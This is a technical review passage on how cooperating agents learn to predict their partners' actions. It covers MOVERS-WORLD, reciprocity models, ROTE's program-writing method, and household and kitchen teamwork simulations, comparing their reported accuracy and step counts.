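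In these two runs, a silent expectation saves one call when it is right and loses four rounds when it is wrong. If a call is about as bad as a round of delay, waiting in silence is worthwhile only when the lifters turn up more than roughly four times in five, though the exact threshold depends on how long the operator waits before calling. The workers don't calculate this, and they turn a request into a silent expectation even if a partner has agreed to it only once. The MIT calendar agent, by contrast, acted on its own only when its confidence in a prediction was above a "do-it" threshold.

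### When a partner drops out

After agreeing to help, a worker in MOVERS-WORLD can change its mind at any time without telling anyone. Some other designs of the period required agents to report a dropped goal, but Garland and Alterman's did not. So when a lifter gives up, the operator waits beside the hand-truck. It can't tell whether the lifter has quit or is just slow, because the box stays where it is in both cases.

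The only remedy is the time limit on waiting. When it runs out, the operator calls to ask about its request and may learn that the lifter has opted out. A shorter limit would uncover abandoned jobs sooner but would also cause needless calls. In the run with the extra-large box, the operator waits four rounds after the lifter agrees, then calls again in round 17. The lifter doesn't answer because it is loading that box.

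WAIT-IMPLICIT makes the problem worse in one respect, because the lifter hasn't agreed to anything and may not know that anybody is waiting. Even a lifter that always reported its changes of plan would then have nothing to report.

### Half as many requests

To find out how much the learned procedures helped, Garland and Alterman made 60 problems, each with three to five boxes to load onto the truck. The workers solved them in sequences, ordered so that every problem came up equally often in each position. Each point on the learning curves is based on 240 runs. The researchers also stored the outcomes of random decisions and reused them, so that luck would not make one group of workers look better than another.

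Garland and Alterman report that the workers needed an average of 38.6 rounds per problem before they learned any procedures, and 21.2 with procedures. They call this a 49 per cent improvement over the baseline. Since baseline workers also improved with practice, this probably means that they needed 49 per cent more rounds than the workers with procedures, or about 31.6. If so, procedures cut the number of rounds by about a third, on top of the reduction from better estimates of success.

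The number of requests fell further. The first two columns below come from Garland and Alterman, and the other two follow from multiplying them.

| Workers | Requests | Agreed to | Accepted requests | Requests not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 19.6 | 73.7% | 14.4 | 5.2 |
| Baseline, tenth problem | 17.4 | 62.7% | 10.9 | 6.5 |
| Learning procedures, tenth problem | 8.7 | 77.9% | 6.8 | 1.9 |

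Garland and Alterman label the first column only "Requests". The figures are almost certainly the average number of requests that all the workers together made per problem, because they include fractions, which a total over 240 runs could not, and the other results are also averages per problem. One conversation can contain up to three requests, so the figures are not numbers of calls. The calculated columns are approximate, because averaging the percentages from each run would give a slightly different result from dividing the totals.

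Workers with procedures made 10.9 fewer requests per problem than they had at the start. Partners would have accepted about seven in ten of those missing requests if acceptance had stayed at its initial rate. The baseline workers are a fairer comparison, because they had solved just as many problems and had also learned which boxes they could lift. They made 17.4 requests per problem, while workers with procedures made 8.7. The difference was split almost evenly between accepted requests (4.1 fewer) and the rest (4.6 fewer).

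Garland and Alterman offer two explanations for the fall. Workers may have made fewer requests that their partners would reject, or they may have anticipated a partner's request or action and so didn't need to talk. The two calculated columns don't cleanly separate these explanations, so the drop in rejected requests can't be credited entirely to better choice of requests, or the drop in accepted ones entirely to anticipation.

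Accepted requests can disappear even if workers don't learn to anticipate them. A lifter with a better plan needs less help. For example, it doesn't have to ask a partner to help put down a box that it should never have picked up. There is evidence that plans did improve. Garland and Alterman found that workers with procedures moved a box onto the truck in the fewest possible attempted actions 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.3 per cent for the baseline.

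Anticipation can also prevent rejected requests. An operator that waits before asking avoids a request that a busy lifter would have rejected, and the lifter may be free by the time the operator asks. A lifter may also agree more readily because its procedure already contains a WAIT-FOR-REQUEST step, which would raise the acceptance rate even if the operator chose its requests no better than before.

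The table shows that workers with procedures finished their jobs with half as many requests as the baseline, but not how much of this reduction came from predicting each other. Running the same problems without the WAIT-IMPLICIT rules would have better isolated the effect of prediction, as would counting how often a partner provided an expected service before anyone called.

### Predicting who will agree to help

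In MOVERS-WORLD, a worker learns when help is likely to come. In *Reciprocating with learned models* (Biswas and Sen, 1998), an agent still has to ask for help but can choose whom to ask first. Each agent is self-interested and helps others only if it is likely to benefit later.

An agent that receives a request decides at random, with a probability that depends on the cost of helping and on past favours:

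probability of helping = 1 / (1 + exp((*C* − β*C*<sub>avg</sub> − *B*) / τ))

*C* is the extra cost of helping this time, and *C*<sub>avg</sub> is the average cost of the helper's tasks. *B* is the balance between the two agents: the cost the helper has saved through the other's help minus the cost of the help it has given in return. The constant β sets how large a favour the helper will consider for a stranger, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point.

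Suppose an agent's tasks cost 10 on average, β is 0.5 and τ is 2. A stranger with a balance of zero asks for help that would cost the agent 5. The terms cancel, so the agent helps with probability 0.5. If the favour costs 8, the probability falls to 0.18. If the asker's past help has raised the balance to 6, the probability for that same favour rises to 0.82. An agent that never returns favours builds up a negative balance and gradually stops getting help.

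Cooperation starts when strangers do each other favours that take little effort. Sen had shown in earlier work that groups using this rule settle into stable cooperation and share the work fairly. However, an agent that needed help asked the others one after another until somebody agreed, and the simulation treated asking as effortless.

Once asking takes time, every refusal has a cost. If each agent agrees with probability 0.3, it takes more than three requests on average to find a helper, while at 0.9 it takes about 1.1. Biswas and Sen therefore had agents learn how each of the others responds to requests of different sizes. Their model adds together two curves:

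estimated probability = (*c*₁*f*(*x*) + *c*₂(1 − *f*(*x*))) / *I*

Here *x* is the amount of help requested, *f* is an S-shaped curve, and *I* is the number of interactions the agent expects to have with this partner. One curve rises as *x* increases, and the other falls. When the partner agrees to a request, the agent increases *c*₁ and *c*₂, each in proportion to the height of its curve at that value of *x*. When the partner refuses, the agent decreases them in the same way.

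If the falling curve gets most of the weight, the model describes a partner that does small favours but not large ones. If the weights are equal, the slopes cancel and the model describes a partner whose answer does not depend on the size of the favour, such as one that always helps or one that never does. In preliminary tests, the agents learned a fair approximation of their partners within a few interactions.

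In the main experiment, agents delivered packages from a central depot to places along roads that spread out from it. An agent could take another's package along with its own. Each agent had 100 packages to deliver and tried to finish as quickly as possible. Biswas and Sen compared agents that worked alone, agents that returned favours and asked everyone in turn, and agents that returned favours and also learned models of the others. The last group asked for help only from agents whose estimated probability of helping was above 0.9.

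Which agents finished first depended on how long it took to ask and get an answer. When this took less than 1/230 of the simulation's unit of time, the agents that asked everyone were fastest. They sometimes got help from partners that the modelling agents had judged unlikely to help, and they lost little time to refusals. When it took more than about 1/80 of a unit, working alone was fastest. The agents with models were fastest between those two points, a range in which the longest request time is just under three times the shortest.

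This range is narrow and its limits are specific to these deliveries, but the reasoning behind it applies more widely. When asking takes almost no time, an agent can find out who will help by asking, so a prediction saves very little. When asking is very slow, the agent may do better to deliver its own packages without using the prediction. In MOVERS-WORLD, however, an operator cannot load its own hand-truck, no matter how slow calls are. Prediction should therefore become more useful as calls get slower, provided that the workers' expectations are reliable.

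The learned model includes only the size of the favour, but a partner that follows the reciprocity formula also considers the balance. An agent could learn that such a partner is generous, ask it for help repeatedly, and fail to predict when it would start refusing. Many of the partners in the experiment followed fixed rules for giving help, and the agents learned only during their first few interactions. Biswas and Sen planned to let learning continue so that an agent could adapt to a partner whose strategy changed. They also proposed letting agents learn by watching others deal with each other, or by sharing their models.

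### Predicting without knowing the partner's goal

None of these agents works out what another is trying to do. Garland and Alterman explain that the workers in MOVERS-WORLD do not have good enough models of each other to coordinate mainly by observation or by recognising one another's plans. A worker chooses a procedure based on its own goals and what it can see of the setting, then expects its partners to do what they did before. Biswas and Sen's agents learn how often a partner agrees to requests, but they cannot tell whether a partner that often refuses is selfish or overloaded with deliveries.

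The operator that waited four rounds for nothing was following a rule that worked as long as the lifters shared its goal. With a model that inferred the lifters' goals, the operator might have noticed that they were busy with other boxes and called in round 8. Without such a model, the workers can learn each other's goals only through conversation. In the recorded calls, a lifter that wants help picking up a box also says that the box is meant for the truck. An operator that learns to wait in silence avoids the call but loses the chance to find out that the lifters are working on something else.

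## ROTE: predicting an agent by writing programs that reproduce its actions

ROTE (Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables) uses a language model to guess the rules behind an agent's behaviour and write them as computer programs. Jha and colleagues designed it on the premise that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then going. A person watching a lifter in MOVERS-WORLD might guess a rule such as "he takes the nearest box, unless a loaded hand-truck is waiting". The workers in MOVERS-WORLD could learn a procedure only from a job they had taken part in, and they reused it with little change.

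### Writing and weighing the programs

ROTE starts from a record of what an agent could see and what it did at each step, usually for 20 steps. A language model reads the record and writes a short Python program that takes the agent's surroundings as input and returns an action. ROTE repeats this until it has 30 programs, which differ because the language model picks its words partly at random.

The prompt steers the model towards finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a few named states and has rules for switching between them. A program for a guard might have the states "moving left" and "moving right", and switch from one to the other whenever the guard reaches a wall.

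ROTE then weighs the programs with Bayesian updating:

weight of a program ∝ prior × *p*(*a*₁) × *p*(*a*₂) × … × *p*(*a*ₙ)

Here *p*(*a*₁) is the probability that the program assigns to the agent's first action, and so on up to the latest action. The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). This favours short programs, because every extra token multiplies the prior by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 0.9, 50 extra tokens make the prior about 194 times lower.

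People who follow a script sometimes make mistakes, so one wrong prediction should not rule a program out. ROTE therefore assigns a probability of 1 − *e* to the action that a program predicts, where *e* is a small allowance for error, and divides *e* equally among the other actions.

If a program gets none of the 20 actions right, or crashes, ROTE has the language model write a replacement. To make a prediction, ROTE runs the remaining programs on the current situation, adds up the weights of the programs that choose each action, and picks the action with the largest total.

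Jha and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that picks up a toy in a simulated house. Some of the programs take toys to the bedroom and others put them on chairs in the living room, and both kinds fit what the robot has done so far. Once the robot has put the toy on a chair, ROTE gives most of the weight to the chair programs and can use them to predict what the robot will do with the next toy.

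Anyone who knows Python can read the programs, including the weak ones. One sample program from the household tests predicts that the agent will explore whenever that tool is available, so its code for picking up and placing objects runs only when exploring is unavailable.

### How many steps it takes to change a prediction

Suppose an agent on a grid has six possible actions and *e* is 0.1. A program assigns probability 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.1/5 = 0.02 to each of the other five.

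Two programs start with equal weight. One has the agent patrol the walls clockwise, and the other has it move back and forth between left and right. As the agent moves right along the top wall, both programs predict each step correctly, so the odds between them stay even. At the corner, the clockwise program predicts a step down and the other predicts a step left. The agent steps down, which makes the odds 0.9 to 0.02, or 45 to 1, and gives the clockwise program 97.8 per cent of the weight. A second step down makes the odds 2,025 to 1.

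Suppose the agent then starts going back and forth. Each step that only the back-and-forth program predicts divides the odds by 45. After one step down, one such step brings the odds back to even. After ten steps down, it takes ten such steps, and ROTE gets all ten wrong if these are the only two programs. A different *e* would not shorten the delay, because it changes the effect of old and new evidence equally. Steps that neither program predicts leave the odds unchanged, since both programs give them a probability of 0.02.

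The replacement rule helps little here, because a program that described the old habit has made plenty of correct predictions and ROTE keeps it. The language model could write a program with both habits and a condition for switching between them, but only if something in the record suggests such a condition. Jha and colleagues also set a minimum of one in a million for a program's probability. If ROTE applies this minimum after every step, the odds can't grow much beyond a million to one, and four contrary steps would reverse them. Each agent in the experiments kept to one script, so the results don't show how ROTE handles a change of habit.

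### Patrols, blocks and household chores

Most of the experiments took place in Construction, a ten-by-ten grid with walls and coloured blocks. An agent can move in four directions, stay still, or pick up and put down a block. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts to control the agent, and ROTE had no access to them. Seven are patrols, including one that sweeps the grid in a snaking path. In the other three, the agent visits blocks of different colours in turn, brings blue blocks together, or carries a green block to a corner.

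To test ROTE on people, the researchers asked ten participants to act out their own interpretation of each script for 30 steps. Another 25 people watched recordings of this play and predicted the next five actions, so the researchers could compare ROTE's score with a human one. In a further study, people predicted what the scripted agents would do.

The household tests used a much larger simulation. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) presents 100,000 chores in plain English, set in 60 simulated houses with 5,819 different objects. A simulated person and a robot share each chore. For some chores, such as moving all the dirty plates to the sink, either partner can do any part in any order. Others specify where things go (books next to each other on a shelf) or the order of the steps (candles off the table before the plates go on). Some chores also include a step the robot can't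 do, such as washing dishes.

The partners do not see the whole house at once, so they have to explore it to find things. A language model wrote most of the chores, using 1,000 that people had checked as examples. It also wrote a small program for each chore to test whether the partners have completed it. People completed 93 per cent of the chores, while the best language models of 2024 completed 30 per cent when they had to rely on imperfect vision and motor skills.

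In PARTNR, ROTE had to predict which of 19 tools a language-model agent would use next as it did such chores, but not which object the agent would use it on. For example, ROTE might predict that the agent would pick something up, but not whether it would be a plate or a toy. Jha and colleagues left out the object because some of the rival methods needed a fixed list of actions.

They compared ROTE with a behaviour-cloning network and with a language model that named the agent's next action directly. They also compared it with the inverse-planning system from *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), in which a language model proposes an agent's possible goals and beliefs and estimates how well each explains the agent's actions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when all three language-based methods used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The first two columns are for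 predictions several actions ahead, and the last is for the next tool only.

| Method | Scripted agents | People | PARTNR agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 47.7 | 30.5 | 43.9 |
| Language model asked directly | 34.0 | 17.1 | 17.0 |
| Inverse planning (AutoToM) | 20.2 | 15.6 | 5.0 |
| Choosing evenly at random | 16.7 | 16.7 | 5.3 |

Behaviour cloning, which uses no language model, also did worse than ROTE in all three settings. ROTE did best with a version of DeepSeek trained for code, scoring 52.2 per cent for scripted agents, 32.9 per cent for people and 53.7 per cent in PARTNR. The method depends on how well the language model writes code. A general-purpose DeepSeek model of the same size could hardly write usable programs for PARTNR, and ROTE scored at most 11.4 per cent with it, compared with 33.3 per cent when the model was asked directly.

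Even so, ROTE was wrong about two thirds of the time when it predicted people several steps ahead. The people who watched the recordings did not do clearly better overall, and Jha and colleagues describe ROTE's accuracy on the next action as human-level. On scripted agents, they found no statistically significant difference between ROTE and people, but the groups were small, so this does not show that the two are equally accurate. The human predictors also had more information, since they saw three earlier recordings of the agent, while ROTE saw only the current one.

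Results varied between tasks, which the averages don't show. ROTE was more accurate than people on some repetitive scripts, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down. People were much better at predicting a clockwise patrol and players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Someone who realises that a player is collecting pink blocks can predict the route to the next one, even if the player has never taken that route before. Jha and colleagues suggest that larger language models might close this gap.

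They also checked whether ROTE was accurate only because agents repeated themselves. Its accuracy had almost no correlation with how often an agent repeated an action (0.064) and a modest one with how often the agent returned to the same situation (0.303). They call both correlations extremely low, but the second is large enough to suggest that some of ROTE's success came from agents that kept returning to the same situations.

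### Data, computing time and unfamiliar places

Behaviour cloning needs by far the most examples of the agent. The network in these tests trained for 5,000 rounds, each with three 50-step recordings, for a total of 750,000 steps, counting repeats. ROTE needed only 20 steps, but its language model had already been trained on a lot of code, probably including many programs for agents on grids, so it did not have to learn what a patrol looks like from those 20 steps. ROTE's advantage would be smaller in a setting that nobody has written programs about.

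An inverse planner can also work from a few steps, but it has to do a lot of computing for each prediction. AutoToM first has a language model extract the relevant facts and propose a few possible values for each goal or belief. With four possible goals and four possible beliefs there are 16 combinations, and the planner has to estimate how likely the agent's action would be under each. If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM considers further mental states or goes further back in time. Zhang and colleagues limit this with a score for each set of mental states:

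score = −*H* − α|*M*|

*H* is the entropy of the answer, which measures its uncertainty, |*M*| is the number of mental states in the model, and α sets the penalty for adding another. AutoToM adds a mental state only if it makes the answer certain enough to outweigh the penalty.

ROTE does most of its computing before it makes a prediction. Writing 30 programs takes longer than asking a language model for one action or running a trained behaviour-cloning network, but ROTE can then reuse the programs without the language model. Jha and colleagues found that, as the number of predictions increased, ROTE's computing time grew orders of magnitude more slowly than that of the other language-based methods. This is useful for a robot that must plan around a person for the next minute. If the person starts a different activity, though, ROTE may have to spend time writing new programs.

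The researchers tested each method on unfamiliar maps by letting it watch a scripted agent for 20 steps and then moving the agent to a different map. ROTE had to predict the next ten actions with the programs it already had, without changing their weights. It was less accurate than on the original map but still more accurate than the other methods. A program that follows the wall until it meets a corner can work on any map with walls, whereas a behaviour-cloning network, which learns from images of particular grids, may learn to turn at a particular spot.

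An agent that walks along walls still has the same reason to do so when a new map rearranges them. When the reason changes, as with the cook whose onions are for a salad, inverse planning should have the advantage, but ROTE's tests contained few such cases.

They are also a poor test of inverse planning in general, because most of the scripts are patrols, which have no obvious goal to infer. With both DeepSeek models, AutoToM scored zero in every setting, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it failed to produce usable answers. With Llama, it did about as well as chance on people and in PARTNR. ROTE's lead shows that small language models are better at writing scripts than at this form of inverse planning. This does not contradict the near-perfect score of the hand-built planner by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because that planner was given the rules of its world.

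### How far behaviour follows scripts

The study of human play provides limited evidence about everyday habits because participants were told to act out scripts. Even with these scripts, ROTE's accuracy with Llama fell from 47.7 per cent on the scripted agents to 30.5 per cent on people. People interpret scripts in their own way and do not always carry them out exactly.

Jha and colleagues examined the premise more directly by varying how strictly the programs had to be finite-state machines. In the loosest version, the prompt only suggested this form. A middle version spelled out what the machine's states might be but left the code open. In the strictest, the language model had to describe a complete machine in words before coding it. The strict version did as well as the others on scripted agents. The researchers report that the middle version worked best on human play, and that strict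 machines did significantly worse than open-ended code in PARTNR, where an agent often has to react to something unexpected.

They conclude that behaviour ranges from automatic to goal-directed, and that inverse planning may suit situations like those in PARTNR better. Their results vary between language models. On human play, going from the loosest version to the strictest lowered accuracy from 30.5 to 24.5 per cent with Llama, but raised it slightly with both DeepSeek models. In PARTNR, the same change lowered accuracy from 53.7 to 44.0 per cent with the DeepSeek code model and raised it from 43.9 to 51.0 with Llama, although the Llama figures are imprecise. Assuming strict scripts seems risky outside scripted worlds, but the effect on accuracy depends on the model that writes them.

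Puzzles give some idea of how much human behaviour a short program can capture when people haven't been given a script to follow. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small changes to a correct program for the puzzle. The researchers ran every altered program and kept those that reproduced the person's answer exactly.

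They could account for 49.1 per cent of the wrong answers that did not look like slips or incomplete attempts. This is a substantial share, since an answer can be wrong in a vast number of ways. But the language model, unlike ROTE, was given the answer it had to explain, so the figure does not measure how well programs predict. The other half of the answers may follow rules that the search did not find, or no consistent rule.

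The programs that matched people's mistakes were on average 19.1 per cent shorter than the correct handwritten ones. The procedure tends to shorten programs anyway, but only by 5.2 per cent on average when LeGris and colleagues applied it to correct answers. People seem to settle for rules simpler than the puzzle requires, which supports ROTE's preference for short programs. Jha and colleagues also found that ROTE was more accurate when its programs were shorter.

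LeGris and colleagues usually found more than one program for the same wrong answer, with a median of two. In one puzzle, the correct rule is to select the least common object, but a program that selects the rightmost object gives the same result in the first two examples and a different one in the third. An observer who had seen only the first two examples could not choose between the rules, and ROTE would consider both only if the language model had generated both.

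### Revising a program after a wrong prediction

ROTE chooses among programs and replaces the worst, but it does not revise a promising one. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested revising programs, using 75 hidden programs that play five computer games. A language model watched a hidden program play, wrote its own version, compared the two and revised its version over five rounds. The model could also design opponents to draw out behaviour that helped show how the hidden program worked.

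In one game about steering a snake towards food, GPT-5 first guessed that the hidden program always moved the snake closer to the food. It then found a case where the snake went up, although this rule would have moved it left. After looking at more positions, it concluded that the program first ruled out unsafe moves, then headed for the nearest food, and preferred vertical moves when two were equally good. ROTE could find such a rule only if the language model wrote all three parts in one attempt.

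The researchers measured the distance between the actions of the copied and hidden programs on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-5, repeated revision reduced the average distance to 0.15, or 0.16 without designed opponents. A single round of Bayesian selection modelled on ROTE reached 0.23. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 0.23 for revision and 0.28 for selection. The setup gave revision an advantage, because the selection method had only five programs to choose from, compared with ROTE's usual 30, and used one round of games instead of five.

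Revision can also make a program worse. Depending on the model, 16 to 55 per cent of final versions were further from the hidden program than an earlier version was. An agent that revises its model of a partner should therefore keep older versions and test them against new behaviour, as Calendar Apprentice did with its rules.

Stronger models copied behaviour much more closely. GPT-5.5, working at high effort with OpenAI's coding software, reduced the average distance to 0.08, which suggests that the approach can now do better than ROTE's results with small models from 2024. The hidden programs were easier to copy than people in one way, because they never changed or reacted to the observer. Rahmani and colleagues also found that copied programs helped language models write strategies that beat the originals, but this doesn't show whether better predictions help a team.

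### When the same situation leads to different actions

A customer visits a bakery every morning and buys either a cheese strudel or a baklava. Both are always fresh, and nothing else in the shop explains the choice, so a program that uses only information about the shop can only guess at random. Lymperopoulos and Scheutz (2024), in *Oh, Now I See What You Want*, developed a method that assumes the customer has a hidden disposition that leads to one choice or the other.

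Their model groups situations in which the agent behaves similarly and counts the actions taken in each group. If two groups have nearly the same mix of actions, the model merges them and soon drops the details on which they differ, such as whether the customer is wearing a hat. If an action is very unlikely for the group it should belong to, the model starts a new group.

When two groups have the same description but behave differently, the model creates a label, *p*, and attaches *p* to one group and "not *p*" to the other. The label has no meaning beyond its effect on behaviour, but it can link several actions. If the customer always sits down for coffee after buying a strudel and leaves after buying a baklava, the purchase is enough to predict whether the customer will stay.

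Lymperopoulos and Scheutz tested this on an agent that gathers wood and makes either a stick or a decoration. Its preference changed every 100 episodes at first and later after every episode. After each change, a behaviour-cloning network had to relearn the task and overwrote what it had learned before. A version of the model without hidden dispositions learned that the agent made each item about half the time, so it often made the wrong one. The full model kept both patterns and could switch between them without relearning. In the long stable periods, however, behaviour cloning eventually did slightly better, because the full model's runs were a little less efficient.

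The researchers then cut down all the trees, so that the agent had to get planks from traders, a situation none of the models had seen before. Each model saw one episode from the old setting that showed the agent's current preference, then tried to act as the agent would. Each lost one point for every step before it finished the item. The full model lost 12.8 points on average for each item, close to the real agent's 12.1 for decorations and 11.6 for sticks. The version without hidden dispositions lost 17.8 and 16.8 respectively. Behaviour cloning lost 20 every time because it had never learned to deal with traders. The other two models had a considerable advantage, because the researchers gave them a planner that already contained the steps for getting planks.

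This method handles an agent that alternates between two known habits better than ROTE does. In the example with 45-to-1 odds, ROTE needed ten contrary steps to undo the effect of ten steps of one habit. A model with a hidden disposition can keep both habits and change only its estimate of which one applies. A program written for ROTE can also include a hidden state, but only if the language model generates one, whereas Lymperopoulos and Scheutz use a fixed rule to decide when to add one.

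Their model still needs evidence of the agent's current preference. In both experiments, it was given an episode that revealed what the agent wanted before it had to imitate the agent, so it never had to forecast a change in preference. At the bakery, it could predict that a customer who buys a strudel will stay for coffee, but these experiments do not show that it could predict which pastry the customer will want tomorrow.

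## Household and kitchen simulations: using a prediction of the partner's next action

If a helper predicts that the cook is about to fetch the flour, the prediction benefits the team only if the helper does something else in the meantime. If the prediction is wrong, nobody fetches the flour. Researchers have studied when predictions help, mainly in simulated kitchens and houses, where they can repeat the same chore with the prediction switched off.

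Most of these studies concern ad hoc teamwork, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. According to *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), the agent cannot control its partner but can assume that the partner is trying to cooperate. An ad hoc agent may have only one job to get used to its partner, whereas the workers in MOVERS-WORLD had several.

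A common test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it, as many times as they can. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version and used behaviour cloning to build a model of human players. An agent that trained with this model did much better with a simulated human, and somewhat better with 60 real people, than agents that had trained with copies of themselves.

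Learning to predict can help even if the agent never acts on a particular prediction. In *Learning to Assist Agents by Observing Them*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2021) trained a helper to decide whether to open a gap in a wall for an agent walking to one of four goals. Opening the gap carries a penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the route enough. Without seeing the walker's earlier behaviour, the helper scored −4.82 on average; the best possible score was −4.47. Watching the start of four earlier walks raised the average to −4.66. First training the helper to predict the walker's actions raised it to −4.59, the same score as training it on the walker's actual goals.

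### Two agents reaching for one cupcake

In *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025) built a helper that plans around explicit predictions of its partner's next action. It works in VirtualHome, a 3D simulation of a home, where it shares chores such as making breakfast with a simulated human. The two can't talk, but at every step both receive the same information about the house, including where the other is.

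The helper predicts the human's actions with "fast and frugal" trees. Each tree predicts whether the human is about to take one particular action, such as picking up a book. It checks a short series of facts and can stop with a prediction after any of them. The facts include the human's last two actions and position, what everyone is holding, the current chore, and whether guests are coming. A simple decision tree then combines these predictions into one predicted action.

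Dodampegama and Sridharan built the first version of these trees from only 1,000 examples, taken from agents with a few hand-coded behaviours. They designed the trees to give few false positives, which are predictions of actions that the human doesn't take. This is sensible because a helper that wrongly expects the human to fetch something may leave it where it is.

The helper starts with one learned model of its partner and compares the model's predictions with what the partner does. It keeps using the model unless the predictions are repeatedly wrong, in which case it revises the model or switches to another.

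The helper's planner is a logic program with rules about the house. One rule is that nobody can take an object out of a closed appliance. The planner treats the human's predicted actions over the next few steps as events that will happen anyway. If the model predicts that the human will open the fridge, the helper can plan to take out the eggs without opening the door itself. If the human does something else, the door stays shut and the helper has to plan again. The helper also uses a language model to predict the next chore, so that it can prepare for it during the current one.

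In one example, a helper and a human have to make breakfast, set up activities, serve snacks and clean the kitchen. Without predictions of the human's actions, they both go for the cupcake, then the candy bar, and later the cutlets, and they need 34 steps to finish. With predictions, the helper picks up a board game while the human takes the cupcake, and heads for the TV stand while the human takes the candy bar. They finish in 28 steps.

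Over 100 sets of chores, the full system needed 26.8 steps on average. A helper that did not predict the human's actions needed about 1.1 times as many, so the saving in the example, where the ratio is 1.2, is larger than usual. A helper that predicted the human's actions but not the next chore needed 1.3 times as many steps as the full system, and one that predicted neither needed 1.4 times as many. Predicting the next chore therefore saved more steps than predicting the human's actions.

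The simulated human may also make prediction look more useful than it would be with a person. It is a logic program too, and it doesn't predict what the helper will do. Two similar planners with the same information and the same chore will often choose the same action, and the simulated human never changes its plan to avoid a clash. A person who saw the helper walking towards the cupcake would probably pick up something else.

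### Seeing, sharing or predicting

A helper could also avoid duplicate work by watching its partner, without predicting anything. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, October 2026) separated the effects of watching and predicting. It gave 1,000 of PARTNR's chores to the simulated human and robot, both controlled by the same language model. The agents sent no messages, and each saw only what was in its own field of view.

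The researchers then tested three additions in every combination:

- **Seeing the partner's state.** When both agents are in the same room, each is told what the other is visibly doing, such as walking or picking up an apple.
- **Sharing knowledge of objects.** When they are in the same room, each learns where the other knows objects to be, but not who moved them.
- **Predicting the partner's next action.** Before choosing its own action, each agent has to write down what it expects the other to do next.

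The table shows results for the most and least successful of the four language models. Success means completing the whole chore, and completion is the average share of each chore that the agents finished.

| Addition | DeepSeek V3.2: success | Completion | Steps | Llama 3.1 8B: success | Completion | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.0% | 3,857 | 60.9% | 77.1% | 4,214 |
| Partner's state | 83.6% | 91.5% | 3,112 | 58.8% | 74.7% | 4,022 |
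| Objects | 82.2% | 90.6% | 2,951 | 54.3% | 72.9% | 4,914 |
| Prediction | 75.2% | 87.1% | 5,486 | 55.0% | 73.0% | 4,243 |
| State and objects | 82.4% | 90.5% | 2,794 | 62.3% | 76.8% | 3,781 |
| All three | 80.0% | 89.4% | 3,551 | 57.2% | 74.5% | 3,890 |

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each combination once, so differences of a point or two in success could be due to chance. Seeing the partner's state made little difference to success or completion, but it reduced unnecessary work with every model. With DeepSeek, the share of unnecessary moves fell from 38.2 to 28.1 per cent. Seeing the partner's state also cut the number of steps by about a fifth with DeepSeek and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but Llama 3.1 70B needed 12 per cent more steps.

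Sharing knowledge of objects cut the number of steps by about a quarter with DeepSeek and Gemini, because the agents searched less. Success stayed almost the same with the three stronger models, but the smallest model did worse. The researchers suspect that this model was confused when objects appeared in new places with no sign of who had moved them, but they did not test this.

Predicting the partner's next action lowered success by 2.1 to 7.1 points in 15 of 16 comparisons, and completion fell in the same 15. The effect on speed was less consistent. DeepSeek always needed more steps when it had to predict, while Llama 70B needed fewer if it could also see its partner's state.

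The agents did less unnecessary work in 11 of the 16 comparisons when they had to predict their partner's next action, and prediction did not make them get in each other's way. Szlatincsán and colleagues think that the agents deferred to their partners too readily, leaving part of a chore undone because they expected the partner to do it. This is worse for the team than two agents reaching for the same cupcake, because in that case the cupcake still gets to the table.

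The predictions were often wrong. With DeepSeek and neither of the other additions, the robot correctly predicted the type of the human's action (such as picking up or walking) only 27.9 per cent of the time, and predicting lowered the success rate by 7.1 points. With both additions, it was right 49.0 per cent of the time, and predicting lowered the success rate by 2.4 points. This pattern fits the idea that wrong predictions reduced success, although it was weaker with Gemini and absent with the Llama models.

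Even these figures overstate how well the models anticipate a partner's actions, because they count a prediction as correct if it names what the partner is already doing, such as walking. When the researchers counted only the partner's next action as correct, accuracy on the type of action fell by more than a third on average. Llama 70B's accuracy stayed below 50 per cent even when it had the location of everything in the house.

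The experiment tests one kind of prediction, a guess written by a language model that was not trained on this partner. Asking for the guess also lengthened the prompt and added a description of the partner's possible actions, so the guess may not account for the whole effect. Dodampegama and Sridharan's helper gained from predicting, possibly because its trees had learned from examples of behaviour and avoided false positives.

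Checking whether predictions help the team also seems to matter. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two sets of rules for Overcooked, one to predict what the partner will do and one to choose an action based on that prediction. After a trial game, the system records which predictions were right and rewrites the rules that caused problems. It keeps the new rules only if the team scores at least as well as before.

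With AI partners, a version without predictions scored lowest in all ten settings, though often by less than the normal variation between games. In six of the ten, the best version considered the partner only while writing its rules and did not use predictions during play. The researchers suggest that some AI partners are too hard to predict for an agent to rely on moment-to-moment predictions. With human partners, the version that used predictions during play had the highest average score in all five kitchens. When a soup was ready, for example, this agent could predict that the person would deliver it, and could start fetching onions for the next one itself.

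### When a new belief should interrupt a plan

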